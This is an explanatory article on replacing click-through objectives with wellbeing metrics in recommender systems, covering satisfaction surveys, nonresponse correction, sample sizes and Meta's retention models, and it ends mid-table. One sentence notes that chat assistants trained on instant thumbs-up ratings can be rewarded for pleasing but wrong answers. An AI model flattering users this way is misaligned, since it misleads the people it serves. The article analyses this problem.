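# User-wellbeing metrics as alternatives to click-through objectives

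## What clicks miss and what a better metric must do

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, news stories or products each user of a service sees, and in what order, from a stock too large to browse. To rank these items, the system needs a number to optimize. Clicks are the obvious choice because they are easy to collect, plentiful and each tied to one item. They are usually summarized as the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click. Operators use user-wellbeing metrics instead of clicks, or alongside them, to better estimate whether the service is good for its users. These metrics include users' ratings of a visit, the share of users who come back, and the rate at which users report something harmful.

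### How a feed gets its order

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient specimen. As X (2026) describes the process, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everyone else. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A machine-learning model then estimates, for every post that remains, the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions. Most of these are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering. Four are not: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

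score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

The value function is the formula that combines many predictions into one score. It gives blocking, muting and reporting negative weights, so a post predicted to provoke them ranks lower. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

Instagram's main feed works in much the same way. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes a weighted sum of predictions that scores a few hundred candidates each time a user requests the feed. Meta tunes the weights through live experiments to improve a handful of company-level metrics.

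*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, treats the predictions in a post's score as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgements. If a forecast that a user has a 3% chance of replying is badly calibrated, more data about replies will improve it, but that data can't determine how much a reply is worth. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, so the same forecast now adds about 37% as much to a post's score.

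Now suppose that the value function has a single term, the probability of a click, and that two items compete for the top place. Users click item A 10% of the times they see it, and 30% of those who click are satisfied with what they find. Users click item B only 7% of the time, but 70% of them are satisfied. The system puts A first. Yet the chance that showing an item leads to a satisfied view is the product of the two rates:

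- item A: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3.0%
- item B: 0.07 × 0.70 = 4.9%

Over a thousand showings, A yields 30 satisfied viewers and 70 disappointed ones, while B yields 49 and 21. Better prediction would not help here, since the click forecasts are already exactly right. The formula lacks a term for satisfaction. (If it counted satisfied views as well as clicks, B would overtake A once a satisfied view carried about 1.6 times the weight of a click.)

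A user clicks before reading or watching, so the click records how good the item looked. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems at Berkeley, called the click an ambiguous signal because it doesn't show what the person thought of the article afterwards. Producers also adapt to whatever the formula rewards. In the same interview, Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, recalled publishers telling the company that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

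Clicks are one kind of engagement, the industry's term for any action a user takes on an item, including likes, comments and time spent watching. Engagement does carry some information about value. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) pooled the experience of staff from seven large platforms, several of which had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent much less time on the service and came back less. In public experiments in 2020, switching users to such a feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People use an engagement-ranked feed more, but it is harder to establish whether they are better off for it, and YouTube's history shows how easily a company can confuse use with benefit.

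### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team was using machine learning to maximise video views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that view counts rose sharply, but users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. In YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the system for over a decade, describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights, clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video, then another, with the same result. A system that maximises clicks is rewarded for each of these views, even though none of the videos showed the highlights.

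YouTube's remedy was to favour videos that kept people watching. It changed how it suggested videos in March 2012 and later announced the same change for search. The new target was the time a viewer would go on to spend on the site, including time on later videos. That September, YouTube summed up the result as "less clicking, more watching" in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012). Goodrow puts the immediate fall in views, the team's previous measure of success, at 20%.

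Watch time dealt with the bedroom commentator, since a disappointed fan leaves within seconds. But it rested on an assumption that YouTube stated in a post: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". YouTube added that more watching meant more chances of revenue. Goodrow later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", and mentioned nights when he had stayed up watching random videos. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through viewer surveys. Under the scheme Goodrow describes, only videos that a viewer rates four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime". Clicks and plain watch time remained in use, and Search Engine Journal listed both in 2025 alongside survey-based satisfaction.

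Nearly all of this comes from YouTube's own account, which is weakest on whether users benefited. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow for the claim that the number of returning users rose over the long run after 2012. In his article, Goodrow reports the fall in views and the company's belief that it was delivering more value, but he gives no figure for returning users.

### Why more use can mean less value

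Engagement is what users do, satisfaction is how they rate what they got, and welfare is how well their lives go because of the system, judged over months. These are easy to confuse. Goodrow's late nights show engagement without satisfaction. Satisfaction doesn't guarantee welfare either, and he notes that some viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In a solo piece about his experience of ranking, Cunningham reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". A satisfaction survey is therefore another proxy (a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure), though it at least records what users thought afterwards.

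The gap between engagement and other measures reflects a difference between two kinds of preference. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, and considered preferences as the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Feed data mostly capture revealed preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would endorse.

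*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host, who only wants the guest to be happy, has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host represents a platform that only wants what is good for its users, so nothing that goes wrong in the model is due to greed.

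Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. For every item, it also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self cares only about the next item. With probability *p*, which the paper calls "moreishness", an item makes it want another, and the user continues automatically, whatever the reflective self wants. The model treats the reflective self's judgment as the user's true interest.

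A visit then falls into two phases. While the reflective self is interested, it gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Once it has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps getting hooked, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each losing *W*. If the user visits at all:

expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

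Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. The reflective self does, however, control the decision to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the expected value is below zero. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the formulas give:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
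| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to maximise session length will settle at 20 items, where the user gets nothing out of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness changes. The longer sessions look like progress to the platform until the user abruptly quits "cold turkey".

Another platform might leave *p* at zero and find content that holds the reflective self's interest longer, raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95. Sessions again double from 10 items to 20, but their value also doubles, to 20. Someone who sees only session lengths cannot tell the two platforms apart.

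In the model, a moderate amount of moreish content can raise both use and welfare before the two diverge, if the items that hook people are also the ones they value more. The model is theoretical, so it shows that rising use can hide falling value but not how often this happens on real services. It assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and it leaves out how past use of an addictive product changes later enjoyment. A defender of engagement could also ask why the reflective self's judgment should always take priority, since people sometimes criticize themselves for harmless pleasures.

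The model does give a reason to measure whether people come back as well as how long they stay. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a later model in the same line, likewise has the reflective self decide whether to engage and the impulsive self determine for how long. But return is a coarse signal, because in the table the user keeps coming back at every level of moreishness up to 0.909, while the value of a visit falls from 10 to zero.

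### Four places to put a metric

Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of "optimising for" a metric, each with its own kind of decision. A holdout, in the second row, is a random group of users whom the company keeps off a set of changes for months to measure their long-run effect.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
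| Holdout goal | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes helped, compared with the holdout group | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after an experiment of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Which item goes first for this user now | Predicted click, predicted quality |

The level has to be chosen before the metric, because each level has different requirements. A term in the value function must be predicted separately for each user and item, before the user has seen the item. A model can learn to predict answers to "Was this video worth your time?" much as it learns to predict clicks, because each answer is about one video. Answers to "How satisfied are you with this service?" cannot be used this way, since they cannot be attributed to any single video.

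Launch tests need a metric that moves measurably within days. An internal Facebook document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, calls measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Such a measure can still be good for judging a system, even if it is useless for training it. In 2018, for example, Facebook compared users of a large overhaul of its feed with a holdout group and found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction.

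Even a measurable metric may give different answers over different time periods. Facebook once removed most of the feed's penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with views up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a short launch test would have favored a change that reduced activity in the long run.

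The effects measured at Instagram are small. Chen and colleagues use the number of sessions as their best available proxy for daily active users, and with 3% of traffic in each experimental group, they could measure it to within about 0.02%. One change they studied raised a post's score when the system expected the viewer to spend longer on it than viewers usually do. Meta launched it on the basis of a 0.066% gain in sessions. Eight weeks later, after further tuning of the other weights, its effect on sessions was indistinguishable from zero, though it still increased time spent. Meta approved another change with no gain in sessions because it spread views across more kinds of posts. So a company's claim that it optimises for wellbeing is unclear unless it says how it uses the measure, which could help rank every feed or only appear in a chart that someone checks twice a year.

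Three metrics are the main candidates for supplementing or replacing clicks. Session satisfaction is a user's rating of one whole visit or conversation, or a model's estimate of that rating. Return rate, also called retention, is the share of users who come back within a stated time. Report rate is the number of reports of rule violations or bad experiences, divided by a stated count of views, sessions or users. Developers who train chat assistants on users' ratings face the same choice of metric, since an immediate thumbs-up can reward an answer that pleases the user but turns out to be wrong.

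## Asking users whether they were satisfied

Services collect clicks as a by-product of use, but they have to interrupt people to ask whether they were satisfied, and few reply. The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou shows a one-tap question on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the question's subject and wording, who sees it, and who replies.

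### A video, a visit or the whole service

Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears once the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The options are "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain", which is included so that people without a clear opinion don't have to guess. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar survey at TikTok. The survey's metric is the "survey like rate", the share of all answers that are "I like it".

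Answers like these can feed directly into ranking, but they miss anything that builds up over a visit. Someone can honestly rate thirty short videos as good and still regret the hour they took. Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes this harm from overstaying, but ratings of individual videos don't measure it.

A question about the whole session captures fatigue, repetition and regret, but the operator can't tell from the answer which item was at fault. If one dreadful video among thirty leads a viewer to rate the visit two out of five, an operator that assigns that rating to every video will penalise 29 decent ones. YouTube has tried asking viewers about the cause directly. A 2023 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues reproduce, gave viewers a list of possible complaints about that day's homepage, including too many "clickbait" videos and too few videos from new topics or channels. The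 answers narrow down the kind of fault but don't identify the video.

User-level surveys cover a longer period. LinkedIn emails members to ask how likely they are to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then computes a "net promoter score", the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019, *Scalable Online Survey Framework*). This kind of question comes closest to measuring what users think of the service as a whole, but their answers also depend on much that ranking can't change. Such broad answers are often too noisy to judge a single change, so one of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted recommended session surveys as a compromise between asking about single items and asking about overall attitudes.

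News services particularly need surveys because many newsletter readers only skim the headlines, leaving no clicks whether or not they liked the selection. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, an academic platform that has emailed personalised selections of Associated Press stories since January 2025. Its weekly survey asks about either one newsletter or the past week's newsletters.

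People can only rate what they notice. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) tested this with answers from a conversational search system. In one of its two studies, deliberate flaws in the answers had no statistically significant effect on users' ratings. Satisfaction still correlated at 0.63 with how factually correct users believed an answer to be, so they cared about correctness but couldn't judge it. Users did better in the other study, which concerned the viewpoints an answer presented.

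### Wording and scales

Facebook and Instagram have both asked users whether a post was "worth your time". The platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted consider this a low bar, because it doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it. More generally, they find it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) found the same pattern when it repeated an earlier Spotify survey at Videoland, a Dutch video-streaming service with about a million users. About 80% of respondents chose 4 or 5, and 44% chose 5. This is a ceiling effect, in which people already at the top of the scale have no way to report an improvement.

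YouTube used a lopsided scale to spread out the responses of viewers who would otherwise mostly choose the top two ratings. A 2018 survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", so four of the five options were favourable. Because "not good" covers everything from the slightly dull to the upsetting, the scale is better at finding excellent videos than bad ones.

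By contrast, a newer YouTube survey asks about a single fault. Digital Watch reports in *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026) that some viewers have been asked "does this feel like AI slop?" since 17 March 2026, with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The wording suggests the criticism to viewers, and they may enjoy a video that feels like slop, so their answers cannot replace a satisfaction rating.

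The satisfaction rate a company reports also depends on how it summarises the answers. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) describes a common simplification, the "top 2 box" score, which counts answers of 4 and 5 as satisfied and all others as not. Using this score, Videoland could report that about 80% of respondents were happy. If it counted only the top answer, the figure would be 44%, and only that figure would rise if people moved from 4 to 5. Readers therefore need to know the scale's labels and the cut-off to interpret a satisfaction percentage.

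People also answer differently about themselves than about others. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post angers the user often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. Answers also differ between whether the user likes a post and whether it is "good for the world". Survey researchers have long asked about people in general to get around certain biases, for instance when respondents are too polite or embarrassed to answer for themselves, but the answers are then guesses about other people.

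Because survey answers are sensitive to wording, companies can choose the wording that suits them. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Choosing a question this way may be sensible for detecting misinformation, but it undermines the survey as independent evidence of what users want.

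### When to ask, and whom

The best time to ask about a session is at its end, while the memory is fresh, but the service often doesn't know when that is. Videoland gets no signal when someone closes the browser tab, and its analytics software starts a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Some platforms instead ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This is easy to time, but the user may have forgotten the visit by then, and users who don't return are never asked. Suppose 60 of 100 users were satisfied, and 90% of the satisfied users come back but only 60% of the others do. The survey then reaches 54 satisfied users and 24 dissatisfied ones, so if they all answer, satisfaction appears to be 69% instead of 60%. If a change drove away more of the dissatisfied users, the score would go up. An operator that asks at the next visit therefore needs to read the answers alongside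 the share of users who return.

Spotify asked in the middle of the session, when a listener came back to the homepage. Videoland's designers considered asking between episodes, but rejected that as highly intrusive. They instead showed a question after seven seconds on the homepage: "How happy are you with your experience on the homepage today?", with five smiley faces as answers. Seven seconds was the average time before users clicked on something or left, so people who found a programme quickly never saw the survey. Most of those who did see it had probably not watched anything yet, so their answers are about looking for something to watch. The answers also come only from desktop browsers, which account for 10% of Videoland's sessions.

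Mood can affect any of these ratings. Videoland asked only how happy people were with the homepage and why they had come, so a low rating could reflect a bad day at work rather than a bad homepage. In a randomised experiment, moods should balance out between the groups and only add noise, but they could bias a comparison of one month with the next. LinkedIn spreads its surveys over time partly so that a major world event doesn't affect all the answers at once. There is less evidence about the effect of memory. POPROX alternates between asking about one newsletter and asking about the whole week, which could help to show how recall changes ratings, but Higley and colleagues found little or no published research that follows users' experience of a recommender over time.

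Randomly inviting a fixed share of each day's users to a survey over-represents frequent users. LinkedIn sends some surveys to members who have just taken a particular action, such as a search. If it invited 1% of each day's searchers, a member who searched on one day that month would have a 1% chance of an invitation, while someone who searched on 20 days would have an 18% chance. LinkedIn therefore considers each member only the first time they take the action in a month. But this means most invitations go out in the first days of the month, when a single news event could distort the responses.

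LinkedIn also leaves at least 30 days between any two email surveys to the same member, and 90 days before repeating the same survey. These rest periods cause the opposite distortion, because the survey reaches frequent users first, they become ineligible, and the remaining pool leans towards people who rarely visit. To prevent this, LinkedIn randomly divides its members into well over 90 groups and surveys one group a day, so that each group is surveyed again only after the rest period.

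The rest periods are there because surveys annoy people. When LinkedIn compared members who were shown in-app surveys with members who weren't, it found consistent short-term drops in its business metrics, which later disappeared as long as it left enough time between surveys. POPROX limited its weekly survey to one question for each thing it wanted to measure, but still got very little participation from its unpaid readers. Neither result shows whether tired respondents give less accurate answers.

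### Correcting for who answers

Suppose a service surveys 1,000 people, half of them heavy users and half light users:

| Group | People surveyed | Answers | Satisfied | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 (10%) | 40 (80%) | 10 |
| Light users | 500 | 10 (2%) | 4 (40%) | 50 |

Of the 60 answers, 44 are favourable, a raw figure of 73%. But 50 of the answers come from heavy users, who are only half of the people surveyed. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each answer by the chance that a user of that type would answer. Each heavy user who replies then stands for 10 people, and each light user who replies stands for 50. The corrected estimate is 40 × 10 + 4 × 50 = 600 satisfied people out of 1,000, or 60%.

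Duan and colleagues express the error in the raw figure as a formula, where *r* is the response rate:

true average − respondents' average = (1 − *r*) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average)

In the example, *r* is 6%. If users who don't respond feel the same as the respondents in their group, 59% of them are satisfied, compared with 73% of respondents. The formula gives 0.94 × (59 − 73), or about −13 points. Online surveys typically have low response rates, so 1 − *r* is close to one and the raw figure is wrong by almost the whole difference between people who answer and people who don't.

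This difference can be large. In a survey inside LinkedIn's mobile app, 0.96% of active job seekers in the United States answered, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the two groups' net promoter scores were 22 points apart. Reweighting by job-seeking status and activity lowered the score by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany, but by only 0.6 in India. But *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) found that reweighting a survey of Wikipedia's readers changed the results only slightly.

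TikTok trains a model to estimate each user's chance of answering a survey, rather than relying on fixed groups. The estimate is based partly on how many surveys the user has answered before. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, 2020) tested a correction for unequal response rates in a model that predicts satisfaction. The correction helped in groups that rarely answer without hurting the others, and ranking by the resulting predictions raised satisfaction in live experiments.

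All these corrections assume that, within a group, people who answer feel the same as people who don't. They fail when satisfaction affects who answers. Suppose that only 100 of the 500 light users are satisfied, and that 4% of them answer, compared with only 1.5% of the 400 dissatisfied ones. The service receives four favourable answers and six unfavourable ones, as in the table. Reweighting again gives 60%, but the true figure is now 50%, and the service couldn't detect the difference from the survey data.

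Statisticians call survey data "missing not at random" when users' satisfaction affects whether they respond. Bénédict and colleagues suggest that a service can correct for the resulting bias if it records who saw the survey and ignored it. But those records only show how silent users behave, so the bias remains unless that behaviour explains both their silence and their dissatisfaction.

Nonresponse can bias satisfaction scores in either direction. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer ratings for customer-service chats that customers had left unrated, and concluded that these customers had probably had worse experiences than those who gave a rating. After a redesign, however, Duan and colleagues expect people who dislike the change to be more likely to respond. Standard demographic adjustments don't remove all the error. *Improving measurement error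 and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) weighted one opt-in sample by age, gender, race, education and region. For people aged 18 to 29, its average error against known benchmarks was still 13.2 points, compared with 2.9 for a sample recruited from addresses. Inviting app users at random avoids some of the problems of an opt-in panel, but if only 1% reply, the app is still relying largely on volunteers.

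LinkedIn tried a second, more complex adjustment and got almost the same results. This is only limited evidence that the adjustments removed the bias, because both methods adjusted for largely the same traits. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained, and that finding out would often require reaching the non-respondents in some other way. A service could, for example, pay a random sample of them to answer.

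Randomly assigning users to the two versions in an experiment doesn't solve the problem, because a new version can change who answers. Yildiz and colleagues, who worked at Google, simulated an experiment in which the new version had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. A plain comparison of respondents showed a gain of seven percentage points. Inverse propensity weighting reduced this false gain only to 5.7 points, even though the simulated analyst could see every trait that influenced both satisfaction and responding. Under those conditions, a regression that predicted the missing answers removed nearly all of the average bias but made the estimates much noisier. When the analyst could see only distorted versions of the traits, a bias of three points remained. It is therefore useful to check the two response rates before interpreting a satisfaction result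 from an experiment. If they differ, the gain may not be real, and the mix of people answering can change even when the rates are equal.

### How many answers a launch test needs

The number of answers depends on the size of the effect that the test should be able to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations of the individual answers. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that a change with no effect will trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five. If about 60% of users are satisfied and 2% of those surveyed respond, the formula gives:

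| Effect in standard deviations | Change in the share satisfied | Answers per group | People to survey per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 points | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 7.8 million |
| 0.005 | 0.2 points | 627,000 | 31 million |

Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many answers. Reweighting raises the required number further, because a few heavily weighted answers make the average less stable. By a standard approximation, the 60 answers in the earlier example carry as much information as 33 equally weighted ones. With weights that uneven, a test would need about 11,300 answers per group instead of 6,300.

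Videoland collected about 3,350 ratings in two months. A test that split them between two versions of the homepage would reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, or roughly four percentage points in the share of happy users. Kuaishou gets under one answer per 10,000 views, so it would need more than 60 million views in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A very large platform can manage that, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than that, even after one to six months, far longer than a launch test runs.

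A company that finds "no significant drop in satisfaction" after a launch test may therefore just have too few answers. With 6,300 answers per group and 60% of users satisfied, a true drop of one percentage point would go undetected about four times out of five. This matters most when satisfaction serves as a guardrail, a metric that must not get worse if a change is to go ahead. It is more useful to ask how large a drop the test could have ruled out. In this case, even if both groups reported exactly the same satisfaction, the test could not rule out a drop of about 1.7 points.

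An operator can make the test more sensitive by asking about something narrower. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' experience of unwanted contact from strangers, but that general wellbeing was much harder to change. An operator that knows in advance which users a change will affect can also survey only them. If the whole effect falls on one-tenth of users, the average effect is ten times as large among them as in the full population, so a survey of that group needs one-hundredth as many answers to detect it. Many platforms also train models on survey answers to predict the satisfaction of users they didn't ask.

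A holdout, a group of users who receive none of the changes, is a better way to measure satisfaction with the service as a whole because it captures the combined effect of many launches. If ten launches each lowered satisfaction by one point and the losses added up, most of the individual tests would miss the drop, but a comparison with the holdout would reveal the ten-point gap with fewer than 400 answers per group.

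## Predicting satisfaction for users who were not asked

A feed has to score a few hundred candidates before the user has seen any of them, so it has no survey answers from that user about them. Other users' answers help little. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a video with 50,000 views has fewer than five, possibly from people with different tastes. Operators therefore train a model on the answers they have and use it to estimate what each user would say about each candidate.

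YouTube was an early user of this method. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and others, which described a deep neural network that predicted survey responses and a ranking system that used the predictions. By 2024, five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted were surveying users about single items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

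### From answers to a ranking

The operator first turns the answers into labels that a model can learn. TikTok wants to find videos to demote, so Yu and colleagues label "I don't like it" as 1 and every other answer, including "neither", as 0. Other systems discard neutral answers, which changes the meaning of the prediction. If 100 people rate a type of video, and 56 are favourable, 14 unfavourable and 30 neutral, a model trained without the neutral answers will learn to predict 80% favourable (56 out of 70) rather than 56%.

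The model predicts satisfaction from features, which are facts about the user and the item. These must be available before the item appears on the screen. TikTok's model uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each user, video and creator) and attributes such as language and region. Meta's models also use predictions from the main ranking system, such as the probability that the user will like the video. These predictions condense a huge amount of past behavior into a few numbers, so a small model can learn from relatively few survey answers.

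The simplest such model is a logistic regression:

P(favourable answer) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The *x*'s are the features, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to the labels, usually with a correction for who responds. Kuaishou asks only people who have already watched part of a video, so a model trained on their answers must extrapolate to videos that people skip at once.

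The operator then checks calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the people asked should answer favourably about videos it gives a 70% chance of a favourable answer. A model that predicts 90% when the true rate is 70% may still rank the videos correctly, but its predictions will have too much influence when the system adds them to other terms or compares them with a fixed threshold.

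Finally, TikTok multiplies each predicted answer by a weight and adds the result to the video's ranking score. After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. An operator that trusts only its model's confident predictions can instead set thresholds and adjust the scores of just the best and worst candidates.

### Asking people whether they will come back

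Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that some of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and others didn't, but in 2024 there was no clear public evidence on this. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since published evidence from Meta, covering a short period, in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts of that kind. The question appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped.

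Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to their new survey question in 18 countries. They ran two other surveys under the same conditions. One asked whether the video was worth the user's time (76,263 answers), and the other, "interest matching", asked how closely it matched the user's interests (58,872 answers). Before running the surveys, they tested the new question on eight people, seven of whom could reliably tell it apart from the other two.

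They then trained models to predict whether each respondent would return the next day. To exclude people who opened the app by accident, they counted a return only if the user watched more recommended videos than the least active 5% of active users. The baseline model used the user's activity over the past 28 days and that day, details of the video, the user's age group and how long they had been on the platform. Each of the other models added the answer to one survey question. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen user who returned above a randomly chosen user who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

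| Information given to the model | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline and "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Baseline and "interest matching" | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Baseline and intention to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with users who had little history, at least by this measure. But accuracy, the share of correct predictions, rose more for users as a whole (from 78% to 83%) than for those with little history (from 73% to 76%).

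These models used people's real answers, which a ranking system doesn't have. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression to predict the answers, treating "likely" and "very likely" as favourable and dropping the neutral ones. They used its prediction, *p*, to adjust each video's score:

- if *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, α
- if *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*)
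- otherwise, leave the score alone

For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, videos with *p* = 0.77 and *p* = 0.95 gain the same amount, while a video with *p* = 0.75 gains nothing. The penalty grows gradually as *p* falls, from 0.01 at *p* = 0.36 to 0.14 at *p* = 0.10.

This caution about demotion is sensible because the model is less reliable for low-scoring videos. Meta set the upper threshold so that people would say they would return for 80% of the videos above it, and the lower threshold so that they would say they wouldn't return for 60% of the videos below it. On those figures, 40% of demoted videos would have received a favourable answer. If the model were perfectly calibrated, that share could not exceed 38%, so the model may slightly underestimate how often people would say they would return for these videos.

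In a 14-day experiment, the change raised sessions per user by 0.030 (95% margin ±0.026) and lowered reported content by 1.36 (±0.11). "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 and the rate of likes rose by 0.169. The results table covers only statistically significant changes and doesn't show whether participants became more likely to say they would return.

The units are unclear because the table's heading gives the changes in per cent, while a footnote and the text give them in percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, so a change in percentage points would make no sense. If the changes are relative, 0.030% means three extra sessions for every 10,000, and reported content fell by about one part in 74. A drop of 1.36 percentage points would be much larger, but it would be possible only if at least 1.36% of content had been reported to begin with.

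The preprint that Bakhshi and colleagues posted in October 2025 has the same confusion over units, and it misreports two confidence intervals. It gives a correlation of 0.63 between the answers about returning and those about "worth your time", but a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75, which excludes the correlation itself. For "interest matching", the correlation is 0.58 and the interval is 0.66 to 0.70. The published version keeps both correlations and corrects the intervals to 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60. Both correlations are between users' average answers within a type of content, and averages usually correlate more strongly than single answers do.

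The published version also makes more modest claims than the preprint, which presented the method as a way to focus on "long-term value and sustained user retention". It states that next-day predictions and a two-week test don't establish effects on longer-run user value, although its subtitle is still "Capturing Long-Term User Value". The gain in sessions is less than half the gain Instagram first saw from its time-spent change, and Instagram's gain didn't last.

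### Asking whether a video matches the user's interests

In January 2026 Meta described a second system, the User True Interest Survey model, which it uses for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks people in a random sample of sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to two classes and trains a small model on them, using the main ranking model's predictions and some new features as inputs.

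Meta compared this model with the rule of thumb it had previously used to identify users' interests. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, precision is the share of predicted matches that were real, and recall is the share of real matches found.

| Measure | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
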